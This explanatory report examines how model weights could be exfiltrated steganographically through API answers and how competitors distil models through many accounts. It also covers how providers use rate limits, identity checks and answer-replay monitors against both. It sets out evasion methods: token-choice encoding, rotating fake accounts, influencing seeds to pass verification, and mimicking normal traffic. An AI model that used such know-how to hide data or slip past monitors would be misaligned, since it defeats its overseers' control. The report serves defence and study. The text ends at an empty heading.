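# Rate limits and identity checks against exfiltration through AI APIs, and the problem of attackers with many accounts

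## What can be taken through an AI API, and why do accounts matter?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large AI models sell access to those models through application programming interfaces, or APIs. A customer's program sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. The model itself stays on inference servers, the machines that produce the answers, which the company owns or rents. The most valuable thing on these servers is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its owner.

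Even if a company offers its model only through an API, valuable information can leave in the model's answers. An intruder can hide pieces of the weights in them, and a competitor can collect enough of them to train its own model to do much of what the original can do. To counter both, the provider can slow down customers it suspects and try to identify them.

### Tokens, accounts, keys and limits

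Providers measure text in tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The customer pays for the tokens it sends (input) and those the model writes (output), often at different prices. Some models also work through a problem in "reasoning tokens" before they answer. The customer pays for these as output, but they do not appear in the answer.

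To send requests, a customer opens an account and creates an API key, a unique code sent with each request to identify the account. One account can have many keys, and OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* asks firms to give every team member a separate one. A key doesn't identify the person using it. Anthropic compares it to a credit card number because anyone who gets hold of one can run up charges on the owner's account. An account is therefore closer to a billing relationship than to a person, since a firm of a thousand people may have only one account and a single person may have several.

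A rate limit caps how much an account may request or receive in a given time. OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, among other things, and a customer has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first. In OpenAI's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens can run out of requests after using few of the tokens. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes separate per-minute limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The output limit matters most for exfiltration because it caps how much an account can extract. A program that exceeds any of the three Claude limits gets an error message and is told how long to wait.

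Both companies set these limits for the whole organisation that holds the account (OpenAI also sets them for projects within it). A customer therefore gets no extra allowance by using several keys from one account, but each additional account brings its own allowance. The limits also rise with spending. OpenAI moves an organisation to a higher tier automatically once its purchases pass a threshold, so an attacker with enough money could raise its limits in the same way as a growing business.

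OpenAI says its ordinary rate limits are meant to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep the load on its machines manageable. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the API with requests to disrupt it. Limits designed to control traffic will not stop a patient customer who stays within them, pays the bill and keeps the answers, unless the provider lowers the limits for that particular customer.

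### An intruder on the server

Weight exfiltration means secretly copying a model's weights out of the provider's systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which the attacker already has full control of an inference server and wants to get the weights to a partner outside.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes why an attacker can't simply send out the file containing a model's weights. The attacker has broken in over the network and can't physically reach the machine to copy the file to a USB drive. The provider has sized the server's connection for normal customer traffic and checks that all outgoing data has the expected format. Rinberg and colleagues add a rule that matters a good deal for accounts: an answer may leave the data centre only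 if it belongs to an incoming request.

The remaining route is the model's answers. The provider can watch and slow this route but cannot close it, because it must return tokens to serve its customers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) starts from this constraint.

An intruder can use the route through steganography, which means hiding data inside output that looks ordinary. For example, changing the last binary digit of each pixel's value in a picture leaves the image looking the same, but someone who knows where to look can read a message from those digits. Text can hide data in a similar way. A language model writes one token at a time, computing how probable every possible next token is and then picking one, partly at random. Suppose that "big" and "large" are about equally likely at some point in a sentence. The intruder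 can make the server choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the sentence reads normally either way.

The outside partner then needs something close to the model's own probabilities to work out which words were candidates at each step. Rinberg and colleagues think this is plausible. The attackers might already have stolen a smaller model that the provider also serves through its API, and could hide the larger model's weights in the smaller one's answers. Or they might have trained a small model to imitate the large one on one narrow subject, and could ask questions only about that subject.

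So the weight thief needs a compromised server that holds the weights unencrypted, a way of encoding them that survives inspection, and a partner to send queries and receive the replies. Brown and colleagues assume the partner uses fake accounts. The attacker may hold more of these than it uses on any one day and rotate them so that each looks like a normal customer's. They also allow for compromised accounts of real users. The content of the queries hardly matters unless the partner's decoding depends on it, but the accounts have to keep sending them because the weights are very large and each reply can carry only a little data.

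Rinberg and colleagues count that size as one of the defender's two advantages. The other is that a model's traffic is predictable, because it consists of matrix multiplications and text. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to make enormous numbers of requests every day, so a great deal of output leaves the provider's servers whatever the provider does.

All three papers experiment on models whose weights are already public. They show that such a theft could work and how a provider might notice it, but none reports an actual theft.

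### A customer who keeps the answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as widely used and legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. It becomes a problem when a competitor distils a company's model without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model.

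Attackers can take material through an AI API without breaking into anything. In the campaign that OpenAI describes, the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to bring out its protected reasoning, the working that the company withholds from the final answer. They broke no encryption, compromised no database and had no direct access to users' stored conversations. Many distillers don't need such tricks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers could have written that prompt, but a distiller can be recognized by the tens of thousands of variations they send.

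Distillers need different things from people who steal a model's weights. They need well-chosen prompts, a large volume of answers, and computing power to train their own model. Anthropic points out that doing this at scale takes advanced chips. Some distillers train directly on the answers. Others have the model they are copying write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which their own model practises and gets a reward for success.

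A distiller needs more than one account for two reasons. First, each account has a usage limit, and an account that runs at its limit day and night attracts attention. Second, Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so a laboratory there has to use a reseller or a false name, and when Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe traffic that arrives through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and unauthorised resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies believe the Chinese companies involved deliberately spread out this traffic so that it is not noticeable at any single point.

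A distiller gets less than someone who steals the weights. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled through an API usually perform well below the original. Anthropic stresses that a competitor can gain powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. These claims are compatible, since a much weaker copy can still be a bargain. Interrupting distillation also protects less than interrupting a theft of weights. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete set of weights is worth far less than a complete one, so a defender who stops the theft halfway has saved most of what was at stake. But a distiller who loses access halfway can still train on every answer collected so far.

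The attacks overlap somewhat. Outsiders with only API access have calculated a few of a model's actual weights. Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and others that recovered a model's exact final layer this way. But that is only one layer, and extracting all the weights through the model's answers requires help from inside the server.

A more important difference is what the provider can check. Hiding weights in the answers changes them, so the provider can run the same prompt again on a server it trusts, with the same random numbers, and look for tokens that should not be there. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues build their detector on such replays, and allow for small numerical differences that occasionally make even uncompromised servers disagree. A distiller's answers would pass this test because they are exactly what the model was supposed to write, so the provider has to judge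 the customer by what it asks, how often it asks, and which other accounts it appears to work with.

### Throttling, and knowing the customer

In both attacks the output goes to an account, so the provider can act against that account. Throttling means lowering an account's rate limit without closing the account. (OpenAI uses the word more loosely, for holding any customer to its limit.) A provider can throttle an account on suspicion, because a mistake slows an honest customer's service for a while but doesn't cut it off. Throttling an attacker's account reduces its output bitrate, the amount of information it can receive per unit of time, so an attack that depends on volume takes longer.

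Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining throttling with identity checks in Appendix G of their paper, which covers what to do after a detector has raised an alarm. Throttling comes first on their list of graded responses. The provider temporarily reduces how much the implicated users or systems may receive, or how fast the model writes for them, while keeping part of the service going. "Know your customer" checks or other identity verification are meant to make "Sybil-style circumvention" harder.

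"Know your customer", or KYC, is a term from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their clients are. For an AI company, it means checking who a customer is before or while serving them. The check might be as light as a text message to a phone, or involve a passport or a company's registration papers.

A Sybil attack is one party posing as many. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. It entered computer science in 2002 with Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which covers forged identities in peer-to-peer networks, where ordinary computers share work with no one in charge. Such a network may store a file on several machines so that no single failure can destroy it, but this doesn't help if those machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur distinguishes the "entity", which is the actual party, from the "identity", which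 is all that others can see of it. He concludes that, except under quite unrealistic conditions, such forgery is always possible unless a trusted central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, an AI provider is a central authority that issues every account, but it can do so without knowing who is behind each one. Douceur observes that, without an authority to consult, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, and that a party with many times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass for that many participants. A sign-up page that asks for an email address and a working payment card has a similar weakness. It establishes only that somebody can pay, so an attacker with money and a supply of cards can open one account after another. Account splitting is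 a form of Sybil attack in which one customer spreads its traffic over many accounts to escape per-account limits.

The recommendation in Appendix G to pair rate limits with identity checks is sensible but brief. Rinberg and colleagues wrote a paper about detection, so they give the pairing one sentence and don't estimate how much the identity check adds or how good it would have to be. Elsewhere they say that lasting, verified identities make random audits a stronger deterrent, since a culprit who can be found has more to lose, but that their detection scheme does not require named customers. Identity matters more for responding to a detected theft. They had weight theft in mind, but a lower rate limit slows an account whether the answers it receives contain hidden weights or good training material.

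Suppose a provider cuts a suspected customer's account to a tenth of its former output. If the customer has nine other accounts, the provider could find all ten and slow them equally, and the customer would still get as much output as one account used to deliver. If the provider finds only one, it reduces the customer's total output even less. A per-account limit restrains a person only if the provider knows which accounts belong to that person, and both weight thieves and distillers have good reason to hide this.

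## How much must be taken, and how long does it take?

A thief who hides a model's weights in its answers has to move a fixed amount of data through a narrow channel, so the length of the theft comes down to a division. Brown and colleagues write it as follows:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days the theft takes. M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

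### A worked example

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, which fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. For E, Brown and colleagues imagine an average user who receives ten pages of text a day. At 500 words per page, six characters per word (counting the space) and eight bits per character, that is 240,000 bits. They set s at 0.1 because the best methods of hiding data in text reach about 5 bits per word, and a five-letter word takes up 40 bits. An attacker can then extract 24,000 hidden bits, or 3 kilobytes, per account per day.

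With 10,000 accounts, the thief gets 240 million hidden bits a day and needs about 33,000 days, or 91 years. Compressing the weights 16-fold first cuts this to about 2,100 days, still nearly six years.

Ten pages a day is what a person might read in a chat window, but a company's program can request far more. If each of the 10,000 accounts receives 1,000 times as much text, about 5,200 tokens a minute around the clock, the theft takes 33 days without compression and 2 days with it.

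Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that the thief finishes before anyone notices. If the defender has the same probability p of catching the theft each day, that chance is (1 − p)^T for a theft that takes T days. They set p at 0.001, but say that the right value depends heavily on the situation. With that value, a theft of 33,000 days has practically no chance of success, one of 2,100 days has about a 12% chance, and one of 33 days has a 97% chance.

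Throttling lowers E, the amount each account receives, but account splitting raises N. Because E and N are multiplied together, extra accounts can cancel out the throttling. The provider has some influence over s, since checking answers against a trusted copy of the model leaves less room for hidden data, but the thief decides how much to compress.

The formula for secrecy is weaker than the formula for time because it keeps p the same however many accounts the thief uses. Brown and colleagues list this among the limitations of their analysis. With p fixed, extra accounts shorten the theft and appear to add no risk.

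Suppose instead that each account has a one in ten million chance per day of revealing the theft. The thief in the compressed ten-page example needs about 21 million account-days regardless of the number of accounts, so its chance of success is 12% with either 10,000 or 100,000 accounts. Under the constant p, the larger number would have raised it to 81%. Adding accounts now makes the theft faster but no less likely to be detected, while throttling still helps the defender because the thief needs more account-days. The real risk of detection is probably somewhere between these two models, since some warning signs grow with the number of accounts and others don't.

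Brown and colleagues assume a thief can control at most 200,000 accounts. They base this cap on a service with 100 million daily users, and suppose that a thief controlling more than 0.2% of them would be easy to spot.

Brown and colleagues apply the formula to a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights. By their figures, taking the weights through 200,000 text-only accounts would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. A 1.5-megabyte image holds as many bits as 500 pages of text, so if each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days without compression and about 4 days with it. If each user also receives half an hour of video a day, even the uncompressed weights could be taken in under four hours. (For simplicity, they use the same hidden share of 0.1 for all media, though they think that images and sound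 may hide more.) A provider that counts only requests would therefore miss most of what matters, because one request for a picture can carry out far more data than one request for a paragraph.

### How small can stolen weights get?

In the formula, 16-fold compression helps the thief as much as having 16 times as many accounts, and it doesn't show up in account records. So it matters whether compression on this scale works.

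Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further because the compressed model still has to answer customers quickly. A thief can compress the model more, accepting an unpacking step that is slow and takes a lot of computation, then some extra training to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues designed a method for this case, which splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a limited list of typical patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times over. After unpacking the weights, they trained the damaged model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the original.

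Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A leading conventional method scored 23.5% at the same size, which is no better than guessing among four answers. As a check, they gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6%, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights rather than come from the extra training.

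There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The compressed model also got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text (its loss, a measure of error, rose from 3.28 to 3.69), so the exam score understates the damage. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse, with its MMLU score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so it's hard to tell whether its size or the lack of training caused the drop.

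The evidence is even thinner for very large compression factors. Brown and colleagues found that they could compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold while keeping its weights numerically close to the originals, but they didn't test whether the result could still answer questions. Their GPT-4 estimate uses 32-fold compression, which is also slightly more than they tested for ability. At about 28-fold, Qwen2-1.5B's score on MMLU had already fallen to 48.4%.

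Compression helps a thief less if the provider already stores its weights at 8 bits each, because reducing them to 1.15 bits makes them only 7 times smaller. Compression also takes computing work on the compromised server, which someone might notice, though Brown and colleagues point out that a thief could do it piece by piece.

The threat remains, because even 7-fold compression cuts a six-month exfiltration to less than four weeks. Providers can also do little to prevent compression. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only 3–10%.

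### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

The value of a slowdown depends on how long the theft would otherwise have taken. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before any human can step in. Their example is an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having.

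Throttling is most useful against thefts of intermediate speed. Suppose the provider in the worked example could slow all of the thief's heavy accounts tenfold. The uncompressed theft would take 11 months instead of 33 days, long enough for the model to lose much of its value. The compressed theft would take 3 weeks instead of 2 days. The weights would still have value by then, but investigators would have more time to find the compromised server. Against a fast theft, throttling on suspicion comes too late, and only limits already in place can help.

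Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detection method forces an attacker to either steal quickly and get caught or steal slowly enough to go unnoticed. They concentrate on the attacker who stays hidden. For a one-terabyte model on a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day, they estimate that their checks on the model's answers would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. The one-day figure is a worst case, in which every bit the service sends out carries stolen weights, so s in the formula is 1. The checks would lower s to below 0.005.

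### How few answers a distiller needs

Distillation has no M, because no particular number of bits completes it. Rinberg and colleagues say it needs an entirely different set of defences, although those they suggest include a cap on each user's total queries.

A small set of answers can noticeably improve a model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, together with the reasoning and answers that Google's Gemini gave through its API. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, compared with 18 for Gemini. Only about half of the 1,000 solutions used for training were correct, so the model seems to have learned a way of working more than a set of answers.

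Getting those 1,000 examples took many more than 1,000 queries, however. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then picked the best 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training the student on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, too close to the selected set's 50% to tell apart on a test of 30 problems. They could have done much of the selection before querying Gemini. For example, they discarded questions that two freely available models could already solve, which doesn't require Gemini's answers. A distiller who filtered first could have made fewer than half as many requests.

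Training agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can take even fewer examples. For *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recorded 78 sessions in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and four doctoral students completed programming and research tasks together. The sessions averaged 42,400 tokens and totaled 3.3 million. Training on them raised the open model GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten such tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model scored only 47.8% after training on 10,000 sessions from another collection.

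This result is striking but probably narrow. The paper's sample query asks for a Gomoku board game, which is also one of AgencyBench's ten tasks, so the training material may have been very close to the test. On other benchmarks, without access to the tools, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50%.

Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student with 3 billion weights went from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on grade-school word problems after training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. A starting score that close to zero suggests that the student may partly have been learning how to set out an answer. On harder mathematics it reached only 12–16%, against 11% for a student trained on questions and answers without the reasoning.
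- Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, doubled the number of recorded coding sessions from 500 to 1,000 and cut a student's prediction error by about 12.7%. But models of that size, 7 billion weights, still solve almost none of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench. Careful selection made less than 1% difference at this scale, which is hard to square with the results of Muennighoff and of Xiao.
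- In *AgentArk* (2026), a very small student (0.6 billion weights) improved with a moderate amount of data, then often stalled or got worse as the amount grew.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. Their explanation fits most of these results. If it is right, a few examples help a lot when the student already has most of the skill, but much less when the student is too small or the skill is new to it.

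More data does seem to make the larger students more capable. A model the same size as Muennighoff's, trained on 800,000 examples from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6% on the same contest. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), a student trained on answers to 1.89 million queries scored 84.3%, though it had a different teacher.

Companies that build competitive models work at this larger scale. Nathan Lambert, who helped to train the open model Olmo 3, discusses Chinese companies' distillation of Claude in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and Lambert thinks this is "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek already had a strong model, so it would need much more data to improve than Muennighoff's student,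 which started out weak at contest mathematics and gained a lot from 1,000 examples.

For two other companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a combined total of 150–400 billion tokens. He thinks this could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of its training.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, published later in 2026, that distillation is most useful for getting a model started in a new field, and that a great deal of further training has to follow. He expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking as companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

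### One rate limit, two attacks

These quantities can be compared with the accounts in the worked example, where one account receives ten pages a day, or about 7,500 tokens, and another receives 1,000 times as much, or 7.5 million. The table includes three public training sets, Stanford Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3, only to show how large such collections are. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives their approximate sizes. The last row counts all the text needed to hide the weights if one bit in ten is hidden.

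| Material | Tokens | One account at 7.5 million tokens a day | 10,000 accounts at 7,500 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 agent sessions | 3.3 million | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 10 million | 32 hours | 3 hours |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 500 million | 67 days | 7 days |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion | 3.7 years | 133 days |
| Moonshot AI and MiniMax, Lambert's estimate | 150–400 billion | 55–146 years | 5–15 years |
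| One terabyte of weights, compressed 16-fold | 156 billion | 57 years | 5.7 years |

A rate limit is close to useless against a distiller who needs only a small amount of data. To make one account spend a year collecting 3.3 million tokens, the provider would have to limit it to about 9,000 tokens a day, or twelve pages, and few businesses could build a product on that. A distiller who wants one narrow skill can get it from one ordinary-looking account in an afternoon or a week, before the provider has any reason to throttle the account.

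The largest distillation efforts need about as much output as the theft of a compressed one-terabyte model. Under rate limits, no single account could collect that much in a useful time, so the distiller has to spread the work over many accounts, just as the weight thief does. Unlike the weight thief, the distiller can take the most useful part first and leave the rest.

That choice weakens rate limits further. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates a distiller's query budget, the number of requests it can make, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. Rate limits restrict only the query budget. Good prompts take a lot of work to produce in large numbers, and Lambert says that finding them is often the hardest part, but a distiller can prepare and sort them on its own computers, where the provider can't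 see them. So a distiller facing a tighter limit can open more accounts, or it can choose its prompts more carefully to get more out of each request.

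## How does a provider decide which accounts to slow?

A provider that throttles individual accounts needs a reason to choose each one. It can check the model's answers for hidden weights, but it has to judge the customer's behaviour to detect distillation.

### Replaying the answers

Inference verification means checking that an answer really came from the right model, running correctly. Rinberg and colleagues propose this procedure:

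1. The gateway between customers and inference servers logs every request and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the random seed. The seed is a number from which the server generates all the random numbers it uses to choose tokens.
2. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of the logged exchanges.
3. The trusted server scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
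4. The provider pools the scores, for example by account, by machine or over a period of time.
5. Staff investigate anything that passes a set threshold.

The check depends on the seed. Without it, a thief's choice between equally likely words such as "big" and "large" would look normal. Many systems choose a word by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. The trusted server can use the seed to recreate those random numbers. If "large" had a total of 7.3 and "big" had 5.1, an honest server would have written "large".

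A mismatch can still have a harmless cause. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on the type of chip and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it always took its top-scoring token. But such differences affect few tokens. *DiFR* reports that with the seed fixed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three alternatives.

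Rounding can reverse a near-tie but not a large lead, so the score depends on the size of the gap. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write it as follows:

score = log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Δ is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the server sent, and σ is the assumed size of the rounding noise. Φ(x) is the chance that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below x. If the server sent the winner, Δ is 0 and the score is about −0.7, the best possible. With a threshold of −5 and σ set to 1, a token fails once the gap exceeds about 3.5, so "big" would pass. With σ set to 0.01, a token fails once the gap exceeds about 0.035. A stricter setting gives the thief fewer tokens to choose from but flags more legitimate tokens.

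The score is sometimes badly wrong. On one model, it gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible rating. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check of the token's rank in the model's own scores, before the random numbers were applied. They call a token that fails the first check "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. A thief who can choose freely among eight tokens can send at most 3 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits when choosing from the whole vocabulary.

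### How much still gets through

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and each model wrote up to 500 tokens in reply to each prompt.

The estimate comes from counting the tokens that the verifier would have accepted at each position, rather than from simulating a thief. If only one token is acceptable, the thief can send nothing, and if there are two, it can send one bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the total was less than 0.5% of the full capacity, which gives the slowdown of more than 200 times. If the full capacity is 16 bits per token, the thief can send less than 0.08 bits per token. This limit covers every possible way of encoding data, so a real thief would probably send less.

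The limit holds only if the logs are complete, the thief can't predict which exchanges the provider will re-run, and the thief can't influence the seed. If it could influence the seed, it could keep trying seeds until one produced the words it wanted, and every token would then pass. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. Speculative decoding may let a thief get more data out.

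The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10^-2, or one honest token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since the paper's graphs show this rate in percent. Results from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also support it. They applied one version of the rule to Llama-3.2-3B, using honest streams of 250 replies drawn at random, with repeats, from 250 recorded replies. They found a dangerous token in 98.4% of the streams, which implies that about four of the recorded replies contained one. The 250 recorded replies had 52,367 tokens in total, so if each of the four had one dangerous token, the rate was just under 0.01%.

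### From odd tokens to a suspicious account

A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens is still too high for the provider to act on every flag. About 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a flagged token. If the provider checked everything, an account that receives ten pages a day would have about an even chance of a false alarm each day, and one that receives 7.5 million tokens would have about 750 false alarms. The provider therefore has to look for accounts with an unusually high share of flagged tokens, because a simple count would mostly pick out its biggest customers.

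Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't specify how to pool the scores, because the defender doesn't know whether a thief will use every token sent to one user, the first token sent to many users, or everything that one chip produces. For a single stream of replies, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues look for mismatches with wide gaps, after measuring how often these occur in honest replies. Simply counting the replies that contain a mismatch wouldn't work, because 41–87% of honest replies contain one, depending on the model.

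The monitor starts with an evidence total of 1. Once wide-gap mismatches are more frequent than they should be, each reply that contains one raises the total and each reply without one lowers it. The monitor triggers an alarm when the total reaches 200. On honest traffic the total doesn't grow on average, so by a theorem in probability it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rates brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

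A thief who didn't know the seed triggered the alarm in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, where honest mismatches are also common. This attack sends less data but is harder to catch:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Thefts detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
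| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models run each token through only part of their network. They produced more honest mismatches, including ones with wide gaps, and these made the thief harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

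Stealing model weights undetected is slow. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, 10,000 accounts receiving 7.5 million tokens a day each would need about seven months to exfiltrate a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold. But a password or an encryption key is so small that it could get out almost at once.

The method is harder to apply to individual accounts for two reasons. The 1% guarantee depends on the monitored prompts resembling those used to measure the honest rates, and one customer's prompts may be very different. Also, if a provider ran a separate monitor on each of a million accounts, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it could expect up to 10,000 false alarms.

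A mismatch also shows only that something went wrong on a server, and the customer may have had nothing to do with it. Karvonen and colleagues developed their version of the method partly to catch bugs and companies that quietly serve a cheaper, compressed copy of a model. If every account on one machine shows the same excess of odd tokens, the machine probably has a fault or an intruder. An account becomes suspicious when its replies contain more odd tokens than replies to other customers on the same machines.

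### How many answers to check

Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because the trusted server can read a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues say this typically makes checking 3 to 10 times faster. The provider also needs to check only a sample of answers.

If 1% of all messages carry hidden data, the chance that n randomly chosen messages are all clean is 0.99^n, which falls below 1% at n = 459 (Rinberg and colleagues give 460). A random sample of 460 messages therefore has a 99% chance of including at least one with hidden data, whether the service handles a million messages or a billion.

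Honest replies also fail the check, so a provider may sample a bad message without recognising it. To collect 100 bad messages with the same confidence, it needs 12,460 samples.

A sample drawn from the whole service also gives little information about any particular account. Taking 460 samples from each of a million accounts would mean 460 million re-runs. The provider could use less computation by sampling thinly everywhere and then checking more replies from the accounts and machines that look odd. This works less well if the thief has split the traffic so that each account shows very little sign of the theft.

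### Signs of distillation

Some signs of distillation are in the customer's prompts. Anthropic looks for very large volume in a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially useful for training a model. Some customers asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use those grades as the reward when it trains its own model by reinforcement learning.

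How a customer uses an account can also be a sign. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A normal customer tends to test a service before relying on it, and one person with a chat subscription can't chat around the clock. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which would make usage unusually high for a personal subscription.

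All of these signs have innocent explanations. A shop that uses a model to write 50,000 product descriptions will send the same prompt 50,000 times with different details. A start-up moving its product from another provider will reach its limits on the first day. Teachers ask for worked reasoning, and companies that test their own chatbots often use a second model to grade the answers. An account that shows several signs together deserves more suspicion, but it could still belong to a software company testing a new product.

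A provider can compare a batch of prompts with normal traffic instead of judging each prompt alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far a batch of recent requests differs from a reference set of honest ones. Comparing honest batches with each other shows how much difference is normal, so a provider can set up the detector without examples of labelled attacks. The detector could flag a thousand variations on one harmless prompt, but it could also flag an honest customer with a narrow business, such as a hospital that asks only about X-ray reports.

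A distiller can also avoid unusual prompts altogether, for example by reselling access to the API. It can then pass on its customers' real questions and keep the answers for training. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) shows that if such traffic has the same statistical pattern as real users' traffic, no monitor that uses only the requests can tell the two apart. If the pattern differs even a little, a monitor can eventually detect the campaign. However, a distiller that copies normal traffic can't choose the prompts that would teach its model most.

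Detection seems to catch a lot of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90–99%. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the programs that flag suspicious traffic, called classifiers, have a false-positive rate below 0.1% at the company. Customers may still have legitimate requests blocked and be charged for them.

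### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

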